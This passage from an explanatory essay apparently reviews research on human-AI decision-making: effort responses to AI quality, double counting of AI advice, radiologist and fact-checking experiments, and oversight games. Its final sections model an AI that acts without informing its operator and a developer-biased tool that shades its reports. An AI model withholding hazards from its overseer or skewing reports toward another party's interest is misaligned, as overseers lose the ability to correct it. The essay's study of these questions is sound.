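If the hospital adds an AI with E = 0.4 and the radiologist decides, her effort falls to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The hospital gets 0.8 × 90 = 72 from her choices and 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8 from the AI's, for a total of 80. If the AI decides, her effort falls to 0.6. The hospital then gets 40 from the AI's choices and 0.6 × 0.6 × 90 = 32.4 from hers, for a total of 72.4. The hospital is worse off with the AI in either case, even though the AI is free and never misleads anyone. The radiologist's own payoff rises slightly if she keeps authority, from 0.50 to 0.52, so she may welcome the AI even though it harms the hospital.

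| Hospital's payoff when E = 0.4 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90 | 50 |
| AI advises, radiologist decides | 80 | 48 |
| AI decides, radiologist fills the gaps | 72.4 | 58 |

When α is 0.5, the radiologist's favourite is worth half as much to the hospital as its own best option, and the AI should decide. If her effort stayed at 0.8, giving the AI authority would gain the hospital 16, because the AI's choice would stand whenever the two disagreed. But her effort falls, which loses the hospital 6. When α is 0.9, the gain is just 3.2 and the loss from her lower effort is 10.8, so the radiologist should decide. The two arrangements are equally good when α is about 0.73.

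The working paper also gives a shortcut for cost functions of this kind, under which the AI would decide in both examples. But the shortcut inverts the ratio of the two efforts, which contradicts the paper's first-order conditions, so the figures here come directly from the payoffs.

The result also depends on how much the radiologist's effort falls when the AI decides. If the cost of effort were e¹⁰/10 instead, effort would fall only from 1 to about 0.94. With α at 0.9, the hospital would get 91, slightly more than with no AI. One fact-checking experiment, described in the next section, found only a small response in effort.

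### When a worse AI is better

Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less capable AI even when a better one costs nothing. In the main example, with the radiologist deciding and α at 0.9, the hospital's payoff is 83 with an AI at E = 0.2 and 80 with one at E = 0.4. The payoff starts to rise again once E passes 0.45, but does not return to 90 until E reaches 0.9. A perfect AI with the right to decide would bring 100. A hospital's results could therefore worsen for years while its tools improve.

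Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI, according to who decides and whether the organisation wants the best AI available.

**Replacement AI** has the right to decide and is as good as possible. It suits tasks that the AI does almost perfectly, and the organisation can aim to do without the human eventually.

**Augmentation AI** advises a human, who makes the decision. Improving the AI helps if the human's aims are close to the organisation's and her effort changes only a little with the quality of the advice.

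**Unreliable AI** also has the right to decide, but the organisation deliberately keeps it less capable than it could be, so that the human stays ready to step in when it finds no answer. This is never the best choice in the main example, where the hospital does best with either no AI or the most capable one on offer. It can be the better choice if the radiologist cares more about the outcome. With b = 2 and α = 0.9, she still makes full effort when the AI finds the answer half the time (E = 0.5), and the hospital gets 95. If E rises to 0.6, her effort falls to 0.8 and the hospital gets 88.8. The hospital would prefer the weaker tool until the better one's E passed about 0.94.

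**Antagonistic AI** advises a human who decides, but recommends options she dislikes. She works harder because she does not want to fall back on its advice. In the earlier example with b = 1, α = 0.9 and E = 0.4, if half of the AI's recommendations are now worth 80 to the hospital and nothing to her, her effort rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the hospital's payoff rises from 80 to 84.6. That is still less than the 90 the hospital would get with no AI.

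In an interview with Miller (2020) for Stanford's business school, Athey gave an example from hiring. If managers favour people who look like them, an AI trained on their past choices will probably learn the same bias. An unbiased AI might provoke those managers into reading every application so that they can argue for their own candidates. This gets more work out of them but leaves them in charge. The company could let the AI overrule them, but then they would have less reason to read the applications.

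Deliberately weakening a medical tool would be hard to defend to a patient whose tumour it missed. The hospital might get the same effect by hiding the tool's recommendation until the radiologist has recorded her own, though she would still know the tool was there to catch what she missed.

### Three assumptions about the AI

The radiologist in the model knows the AI's true capability, but buyers often do not, and a vendor's test results can also mislead the staff. Suppose E is 0.4 and the radiologist believes it is 0.7. If she has the right to decide, her effort falls to 0.65 and the hospital gets 72.5 instead of 80. Overselling a tool can therefore do harm even after the hospital has bought it, because staff who expect fewer gaps make less effort to compensate for them.

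Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, drops the assumption that the organisation knows how good the AI is. In his framework, the organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independently validated process. It adjusts the weight as evidence arrives, and treats the AI's stated confidence as separate from its record. In simulations, this policy did best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When quality was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved straight back towards the validated process did better. Averaging works for decisions such as how to divide a portfolio, but not for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to order a biopsy. For those, a hospital could let the tool decide a growing share of cases, starting with the least risky.

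The AI in Athey and colleagues' model also reports only facts that others can verify, and makes no recommendation when it has learned nothing. Suppose instead that a tool gives an answer for every image. It is right just as often, in 40% of cases, but its answers in the rest are useless, and it has the right to decide. The radiologist's findings then never count, so she makes no effort, and the hospital gets 40 instead of 72.4. It gets even less if some of the wrong answers do harm. A tool that reliably flags the images it cannot answer is therefore worth more than an equally accurate one that always answers, because the radiologist then knows where her effort will count.

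Finally, the AI in the model always identifies the option that is best for the principal. A developer with other products to sell may not build it that way. In the case where α is 0.5 and the AI should decide, the hospital's payoff falls from 58 to 46 if the AI picks an option worth 70 to the hospital instead of 100. That is less than the 50 the hospital would get with no AI. Moving authority from a biased employee to a tool helps only if the tool is less biased than she is, and the hospital may know much more about the employee than about the tool.

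### Recruiters with good and bad advice

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* provides early experimental evidence on whether people put in less effort when AI is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided which applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and up to $20 more for accuracy.

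He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or none, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters assessed four applications without AI and then eight with it, learning after each decision whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

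Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI and followed the advice less often. They were also slightly more accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not when decisions were scored simply as right or wrong. The advantage of the weaker AI came mainly from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to depart from its advice, though this willingness made them less accurate when the AI was perfect.

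These results support the claim that people work less when the advice is better. They give much weaker support to the idea that an employer should choose worse advice. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the recruiters' accuracy from the paper's regression results:

| Recruiter's AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of recruiter with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
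| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

An employer who wanted as many correct decisions as possible would have let the better AI decide alone. The recruiters who used it overrode enough of its good recommendations to lower accuracy by about ten percentage points, which suggests that they followed it too little. They also had little to add, since the applications came from the same survey data that engineers had used to build the two imperfect AIs. A radiologist who has talked to the patient may have more to contribute.

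Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words might have affected their effort. If so, an employer could keep people alert by describing a good tool more cautiously, without making it worse.

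### When checking is a choice

The radiologist described by Athey and colleagues investigates the case for herself. In practice, an overseer often starts from the AI's answer and decides how thoroughly to check it. Dell'Acqua models this choice with a recruiter who can be certain of the right answer by making an effort, and does so only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt. A more precise AI leaves less doubt in each case, but the recruiter also checks fewer cases. The overall error rate can therefore rise before it falls as the AI becomes more precise.

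*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI and, if so, how much effort to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Her employer loses more from a failure than she does, so the two can disagree about how much checking is worthwhile.

In their main illustration, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and also bears 30% of the cost of her effort. Working alone, she succeeds 75% of the time. Suppose doing the task costs her 2, so that working alone gives her 2.5, and she is so poor at spotting the AI's errors that checking is not worthwhile. An AI that succeeds 60% of the time would give her 2.4, so she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 65%, delegating gives her 3.1,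 so she hands over the whole task. The employer's payoff then falls from 6.9 to 4.9 because the success rate has dropped from 75% to 65%.

The same AI helps a colleague who is good at checking. If she finds it worthwhile to check hard enough to catch 71% of its errors, and corrects three-quarters of those she catches, the success rate rises to about 84% and the employer's payoff to about 9.4. The two workers were equally good before the AI arrived, and the hospital may never have had a reason to find out which was the better checker.

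Both workers in this example are careful and judge the AI correctly. Even so, a small improvement in the tool can make such a worker stop doing the task herself, so a hospital that had no problems with one version may suddenly have them with the next. Huang and colleagues also analyse a worker who overestimates the AI, and find that she delegates even more.

Huang and colleagues show how to estimate their model's quantities from chest X-ray readings, using one clinician as an illustration. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI. Under the model's assumptions, these figures imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. But there were only 38 cases, so the clinician's success rates represent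 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI. They do not offer the exercise as a test of their model.

An employer could respond by training people to check. In the model, this often raises a worker's value more than making her faster at the task. The employer could also reward checking directly, which in the model makes careful checking worthwhile for more workers and reduces the losses from unchecked delegation, but it must be able to observe the effort it is paying for. The hospital can easily record how long a radiologist spends on an image, but she can leave the image open without looking at it. It could instead add some old images whose drafts contain known errors and pay her for the errors she finds.

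## Combining what the human knows with what the AI knows

A radiologist who studies every image carefully must still decide how much weight to give the AI tool's output. The usual argument for leaving the decision with her is that she has contextual information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation. Without a cough, blood and cancer become more plausible. The radiologist may learn about the cough from the referring doctor's notes. An AI trained only on images can't use those notes, and privacy rules make them slow and costly to collect for training.

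Two sources with different information can be far more useful together than separately. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has tested the patient, an alarm means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both raise an alarm and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%. A hospital that treats patients only when disease is more likely than not would therefore treat after two alarms but not after one.

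In theory, showing the radiologist the AI's opinion cannot make her decisions worse on average. This assumes that she is a Bayesian, someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and that she knows how reliable each source is and how the sources are related. She can then use the AI's opinion when it helps and ignore it otherwise. A hospital staffed by such radiologists would show them the tool's output on every image.

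### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 20% of patients like this one have cancer, so the odds of cancer are 1 to 4. The radiologist notices a feature in the image that is four times as common in patients with cancer as in patients without cancer. She multiplies the odds by 4 and gets even odds, or a 50% chance of cancer.

The AI then flags the image because of the same feature. If it has detected nothing else, the flag adds no new evidence, and her estimate should stay at 50%. But if she treats the flag as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again and arrives at 80%. If the hospital does a biopsy whenever the chance exceeds 70%, this patient gets one that the evidence does not justify.

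If the AI had based its flag on an equally informative blood test that she had not seen, 80% would have been correct. So to decide how far to change her mind, she needs to know both how accurate the AI is and how much of its evidence she already has.

Double counting can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she puts the chance of cancer at 50%, and an AI that reads the same image more skilfully puts it at 30%. If the AI's estimate already reflects everything she saw, she should lower hers to 30%. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she raises hers to 63%, because 30% is above the starting figure of 20%.

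Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake of counting the same evidence twice "signal dependence neglect". They distinguish it from automation neglect, giving the AI's information too little weight relative to one's own, and automation bias, giving it too much. Automation neglect alone is fairly harmless. A radiologist who underweights the AI but otherwise reasons correctly adjusts her judgment in the right direction, though not far enough, so whenever the AI changes her decision, the change is justified. If she counts evidence twice, she can do worse with the AI than without it.

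### What AI predictions did for 227 radiologists

To find out which mistakes professionals make, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. They read some images without further information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output and learned that it used only the image.

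Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists. The specialists had seen the clinical history and the AI had not, so the standard was harder for the AI to meet.

The AI was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85. The best statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' reports would have scored 0.88, so the reports contained information that was missing from the AI's predictions.

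However, seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. They also took about 4% longer with the AI. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. The radiologists did better when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent and worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to their own information and to the AI's. A Bayesian would give both a weight of 1, after allowing for any overlap. The radiologists gave their own information a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26, and in the best-fitting model they treated the two as independent.

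In the first example above, a radiologist with these weights would raise her estimate from 50% to about 59%. That is too high, but much closer to the correct estimate than 80%, because underweighting the AI offsets most of the double counting. In the second example, she would raise her estimate to about 53% when she should lower it to 30%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that double counting would move radiologists' estimates in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, showing them the AI's prediction made their estimates worse on average.

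They then worked out who should read each case, given the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. The best division also depends on how the cost of a missed diagnosis compares with the cost of a radiologist's time, which is about $10 per patient. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss costs a great deal, radiologists should be involved in about half of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI assistance.

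The paper is dated August 2026, but its evidence is older. The algorithm was published in 2019, and Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reported the main results in July 2023, so the sessions behind them took place earlier. A newer tool might be much more accurate, and radiologists may have since learned to use such tools better, although about 60% of the participants already had some experience with them. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether the findings apply to generative AI, which can write a report or answer questions as well as give a probability.

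The average also hides large differences between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

### How much overlap is too much

Amin and colleagues offer a general way to tell when AI advice will help. They divide its effect into two parts:

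effect of advice = value of the AI's new information − loss from using the advice badly

The first part is what an ideal decision-maker would gain from the advice, given what the human already knows. An AI can therefore score very well on its own and still be a poor adviser to an expert, because she may already know most of what it knows. Advice does harm when the second part is larger than the first.

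To measure this, Amin and colleagues imagine that the truth leaves many small clues, of which the human and the AI each see some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human also has. The more clues a party has, the greater its precision, which is the inverse of the variance of its errors. Let k be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the human's information and a that of the AI's. Suppose that the human's only mistake is to treat the AI's information as independent of hers. From these assumptions, one can work out that her expected squared error with the AI is

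(T + 2λa) / T², where T = k + h + a.

Without the AI, it is 1/(k + h). Comparing the two shows that advice helps when

a > (2λ − 1)(k + h).

If λ is one half or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so even a weak AI helps. If λ is greater, the AI must be strong enough to make up for the double counting. The table shows the expected errors when k and h are both 1. Lower numbers are better.

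| AI's precision (a) | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, 40% overlap | Human with AI, 70% overlap | Human with AI, 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.480 | 0.514 | 0.537 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.430 | 0.495 | 0.537 |
| 1.1 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.529 |

At 40% overlap, the human with advice does best until the AI's precision reaches about 1.7, after which the AI does better alone. At 70%, advice from the weakest AI makes her decisions worse, advice from the middle one helps slightly, and the strongest should decide alone. At 90%, she should never see the advice, and the hospital should rely on whichever of the two is better.

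In the model, a better AI that draws on the same kind of data has roughly the same overlap with human knowledge as its predecessor, because it picks up clues that are familiar and unfamiliar to the human in the same proportion. A new X-ray tool that reads images more accurately may therefore be no easier for radiologists to use. A tool that also uses data they never see would reduce the overlap.

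The model makes the strong assumptions that the human knows exactly how good the AI is and that the human's skill never changes. Real radiologists also underweight the AI, which reduces the double counting. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, so the conclusion depends partly on whether hospitals can teach them to.

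### Dividing cases between people and an AI

If AI advice helps in some cases and harms in others, an organisation must choose which cases to give to the AI and what to tell people about the rest. There are too many possible rules to test them all, so Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky propose a shortcut in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026). They measure a single curve, V(x), which is the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after the AI reports a probability x.

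They tested this on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. Participants could look things up and earned a bonus for each correct answer. An AI fact-checker, OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

When the AI reported a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, whereas the AI would have been right only half the time. When it reported a probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. The AI should therefore decide the cases in those two ranges, and people should decide the rest.

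The shape of the curve also shows how much to tell people. When they knew only that about 65% of all statements were true, the curve predicted they would be right 67% of the time. Splitting the statements into three groups and telling people the average probability that a statement in each group was true (24%, 57% and 81%) gave predicted accuracies of 73%, 64% and 79%. More detail was better overall because the gains in the outer groups outweighed the loss in the middle one. If people had stopped making an effort whenever the AI reported high confidence, as the model of Athey and colleagues allows, the curve could have dipped at the ends and telling them less might have been better.

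In the second stage, 2,000 new participants each worked under five different rules:

| Who decides | What people learn from the AI about their cases | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Only the average for such cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | Its estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
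| People decide everything | One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | Only the average for all statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the cases between people and the AI raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, so the people contributed something. But once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the others added only 0.2 points, which could easily have been chance. Radiologists also got no benefit from seeing uncertain predictions. In both experiments, people and the AI did well by working on different cases.

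An organisation that must leave every decision to a person should still show them the AI's estimate. Showing it raised accuracy by about 3.5 points compared with no advice, and a three-level signal worked as well.

The method assumes that only the reported probability affects a person's accuracy, which was not quite true. Participants without advice did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them. The prediction was off by 1.6 points, which did not change which rule was best.

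People also worked a little less when they saw the AI's estimates. They spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48, and the other measures of effort fell by around a tenth. But the chance that their own information would have led them to the right answer fell by only about 0.1 points. It fell by more, 2.7 points, for statements that the AI was confident were false. The danger that good advice makes people careless was therefore small in this experiment, where each statement took under a minute and participants were paid for accuracy.

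### Trusting oneself too much or the AI too little

Both groups responded too weakly to the AI, but the two papers give different reasons. The radiologists discounted the AI's information, while the fact-checkers, according to Agarwal and colleagues, mostly overestimated their own information. Of the statements the fact-checkers called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Perfect reasoning would have raised their accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and giving the AI proper weight by only 0.1.

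Part of the disagreement comes from how the two papers define neglect. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to both groups, the results were as follows:

| | Weight on AI's information | Weight on own information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.50 |

The radiology paper defines neglecting the AI as giving it less weight than one's own information, and both groups did this. The fact-checking paper compares each weight with the one a Bayesian would use. By that standard, the fact-checkers gave the AI almost the right weight and their own information far too much.

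The two groups still made different mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways too. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement, which could have taught them how much to trust the AI. Their judgements were also only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20 after accounting for whether the statement was true), whereas the radiologists and their AI were looking at the same image. The researchers also used different methods to estimate people's private information. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that gave professionals and amateurs the same task.

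How a hospital should train a radiologist who gives too little weight to an AI tool depends on why she does so. If she distrusts the tool, she might benefit from seeing its record on the hospital's own patients. If she overestimates her own accuracy, she needs to see her own record, and more proof that the tool is accurate may change little.

### Changing only what the AI could not know

Someone who gives the AI the right weight on average can still err by giving it the same weight every time. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) call this naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

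Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 coats next week. The manager guesses 120, but she has no information that the algorithm lacks. If she averages the two figures and orders 110, she makes the forecast worse. The following week, the algorithm again predicts 100, but she knows about an advertising campaign that will raise sales to 140. She averages the figures again, orders 120 and runs out. She should have used the algorithm's figure in the first week and her own in the second.

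In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. People tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, using a fixed weight, which increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used reduced errors by 25%, even though they could not see how it worked. In a third, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's prediction only to account for information it did not have. This reduced errors by 34%.

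*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what they alone know. A complete forecast from the shop manager would include her errors about things the algorithm already predicts well. Those errors stay out of the result if she says only that the campaign will sell 40 extra coats. The paper proves, in simplified models with random human error, that asking for the adjustment leads to better predictions than asking for a complete forecast.

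A hospital could use the same approach by asking the radiologist to name the fact behind any change she makes to the tool's estimate, such as a recent operation. But telling people what the tool uses may not be enough. The radiologists in the experiment knew that their AI used only the image, yet they still treated its predictions as independent of what they saw in it. Two readings of one X-ray are also harder to separate than an advertising campaign and past sales.

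In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and the evidence suggests that they made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to striking events.

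A ban on overrides would have improved most of these judges' decisions but wasted the knowledge of the best judges. An organisation could instead track each person's overrides and give more freedom to those who do well. Identifying those people takes a long time when overrides are rare. Some decisions are also hard to assess because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A court can't observe whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial, and a hospital may never learn whether a patient it sent home had cancer.

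### When the AI gains access to the context

The fact-checking experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Agarwal and colleagues later estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol (with web search enabled), a leading model of mid-2026. They applied the V(x) curve from the first stage to the new model's estimates for 5,000 statements, without running the experiment again.

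Sol was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o. Under the best division of cases, people would decide 13.9% of them with Sol, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. People would beat Sol only slightly on those cases, so the gain over leaving everything to the AI would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would be 83.0%, which is 3.4 points lower than Sol's accuracy alone. With GPT-4o, requiring a human decision improved little on the AI's own accuracy.

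The estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. Sol's true accuracy is also uncertain, because in 12 of 20 apparent errors that were checked, the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous. The people were also amateurs checking facts from Wikipedia, and an AI with web search can find nearly everything they can. A radiologist, by contrast, may have information that no search would reveal.

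Still, the radiology experiment tested only recorded context, such as doctors' notes, vital signs and laboratory results, and not what a patient says in the corridor. These records are difficult to collect for training, but a hospital could feed them into a tool that can read them. The radiologists' measured advantage therefore came from the kind of context that an AI is most likely to gain.

In Amin and colleagues' model, giving the tool this information makes it more accurate, but also increases the overlap if the radiologist already uses the new clues. She then has less to add and more evidence to count twice. In the earlier table, when the AI's precision is 0.9, increasing the overlap from 40% to 90% raises her error from 0.430 to 0.537, which is worse than if she worked alone. Connecting a hospital's tool to patient records could therefore make its radiologists' assisted decisions less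 accurate even though the tool itself has improved.

A hospital can test the argument that the radiologist should decide because she knows more about the patient. It could have radiologists read a sample of old images with and without the patients' histories, and compare both sets of readings with the tool's. The result may change when the tool gains a new source of data, so the hospital would need to repeat the test then. If facts that would decide a patient's case are missing from the records, staff would also need a way to report them before the tool's decision takes effect.

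## When the AI knows more than its supervisor

Sometimes an AI system has information that its supervisor lacks. A robot may have detected a crack in a shelf, or a program may have read far more code than its supervisor ever will. She can stop the system, but she can learn that there is a reason to stop it only from its report. Whether she can rely on that report depends partly on whose interests the system serves, though harm can occur even when it serves hers.

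### A request that the operator would ignore

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) assumes that a person and an AI share a goal. As in an earlier model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the AI has to learn what the person wants. Tong adds that the AI knows whether its proposal is hazardous, while the person does not.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound or about to give way. The operator can't read the sensors, but only she knows how much each outcome matters to her.

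| Result | Worth to the operator | Chance if the shelf is sound | Chance if it is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Item falls | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Normal pick, shelf unstable later | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | 200 | 15% | 0% |
| Pick 30% faster | 500 | 80% | 0% |
| **Average worth** | | **+430** | **−840** |

Stopping the robot is worth 0 to the operator. Before the robot inspects the shelf, the chance of damage is 30%, so letting it go ahead is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. She therefore trusts it, and would stop it only if the chance of damage were above 34%.

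Suppose the robot finds that the shelf is damaged. It can act at once, before the supervisor can intervene, or ask her first, which costs them 100. But she treats a request as routine and still assumes a 30% chance of damage, so she would approve. Since asking wouldn't change the outcome, the robot goes ahead without asking, and nine times in ten the stack topples or the item falls.

If both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged, a request raises the operator's estimate of the chance of damage to 100%, and she stops the robot. The robot does not know her priorities, and Tong assumes it sees a 50% chance that she would accept the grasp even from a damaged shelf. Asking therefore saves 840 half the time, or 420 on average, which leaves 320 after the 100 cost of asking. Since 30% of shelves are damaged, the average gain is 0.3 × 320 = 96 per proposal. Asking is worthwhile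 whenever the chance that she would reject the grasp is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how rare damage is, because the robot asks only after finding it.

The request works only if the robot makes it sparingly. If the robot asked about every shelf, the operator would learn nothing from a request and would approve as before. She can tolerate some false alarms, but fewer when real hazards are rare. If only 5% of shelves were damaged, she would start to ignore requests once the robot asked about more than roughly 10% of the sound ones.

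Tong also considers what happens when the robot makes the same proposal repeatedly. The operator can learn from accidents, and in the example one grasp from a damaged shelf is enough, since even the mildest result raises her estimate to 46%. But the average loss from learning this way is 840. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will approve this time, so that she knows about the damage by the next round. When the next round matters 90% as much as the current one, asking is better than never asking if the chance that she minds is above about 13%.

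The paper is a theoretical preprint about an invented warehouse, with no experiment. Its robot is never wrong about the shelf, and the operator can override it only if it asks. Real operators often have a stop button, but it would help little here because the paper's operator sees nothing alarming. Tong suggests the same problem would arise if a chief executive who could not read the code supervised a coding agent, and the agent found a hidden fault that its proposed change would expose.

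Tong also gives the robot and the operator the same payoff, so neither has a reason to mislead or ignore the other. In practice, the person's own interests may give them such a reason. Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, study a truthful AI whose user would rather it were wrong, either to look better than it or to share the blame. Suppose a radiologist values a correct reading at 1, a mistake she shares with the tool at −1 and a mistake she makes alone at −5. She will depart from the tool's reading only if she is more than 75% sure that it is wrong. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the patient would want her to depart from it once she is more than 50% sure.

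### What a biased adviser can credibly say

The AI's report may also serve the interests of someone other than the supervisor. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much an informed adviser can convey when its interests differ from the listener's. Economists call such messages cheap talk if they are free to send and nobody can check them.

Suppose the urgency of a follow-up lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The tool can measure the true value, and the radiologist wants the action taken to match it. But the developer profits from follow-ups and has built the tool to favour an action 0.1 above the true value, and the radiologist knows about this bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action taken and the one that side prefers.

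As in the earlier example of timing a scan, precise scores would not be credible because the tool would exaggerate them and the radiologist would discount them. Broad categories can be credible because the tool could exaggerate only by jumping to the next category, which may be a bigger exaggeration than its objective rewards.

With two categories, "low" and "high", the dividing line must be where the tool is indifferent between them. Call it t. After "low" the radiologist acts on the average of that range, t/2, and after "high" on (1 + t)/2. At the line, the tool's preferred action, t + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two:

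t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 0.3.

The radiologist acts on 0.15 when the tool reports "low" and on 0.65 when it reports "high". If the true value is 0.2, the tool's objective is best met if she acts on 0.3. Because 0.3 is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, the tool truthfully reports "low".

A third category will not fit. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, shows that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 in this case. The second range would be more than 0.4 wide and the third more than 0.8, which together exceed the scale's length of 1.

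*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) proposes a test of honesty for language models whose preferences differ from the user's, and calculates the dividing lines for several levels of bias. The table adds rows for biases of 0.10 and 0.25. It also adds the radiologist's typical error, which is the square root of her average squared error.

| Adviser's bias | Most categories possible | Dividing lines | Typical error |
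|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

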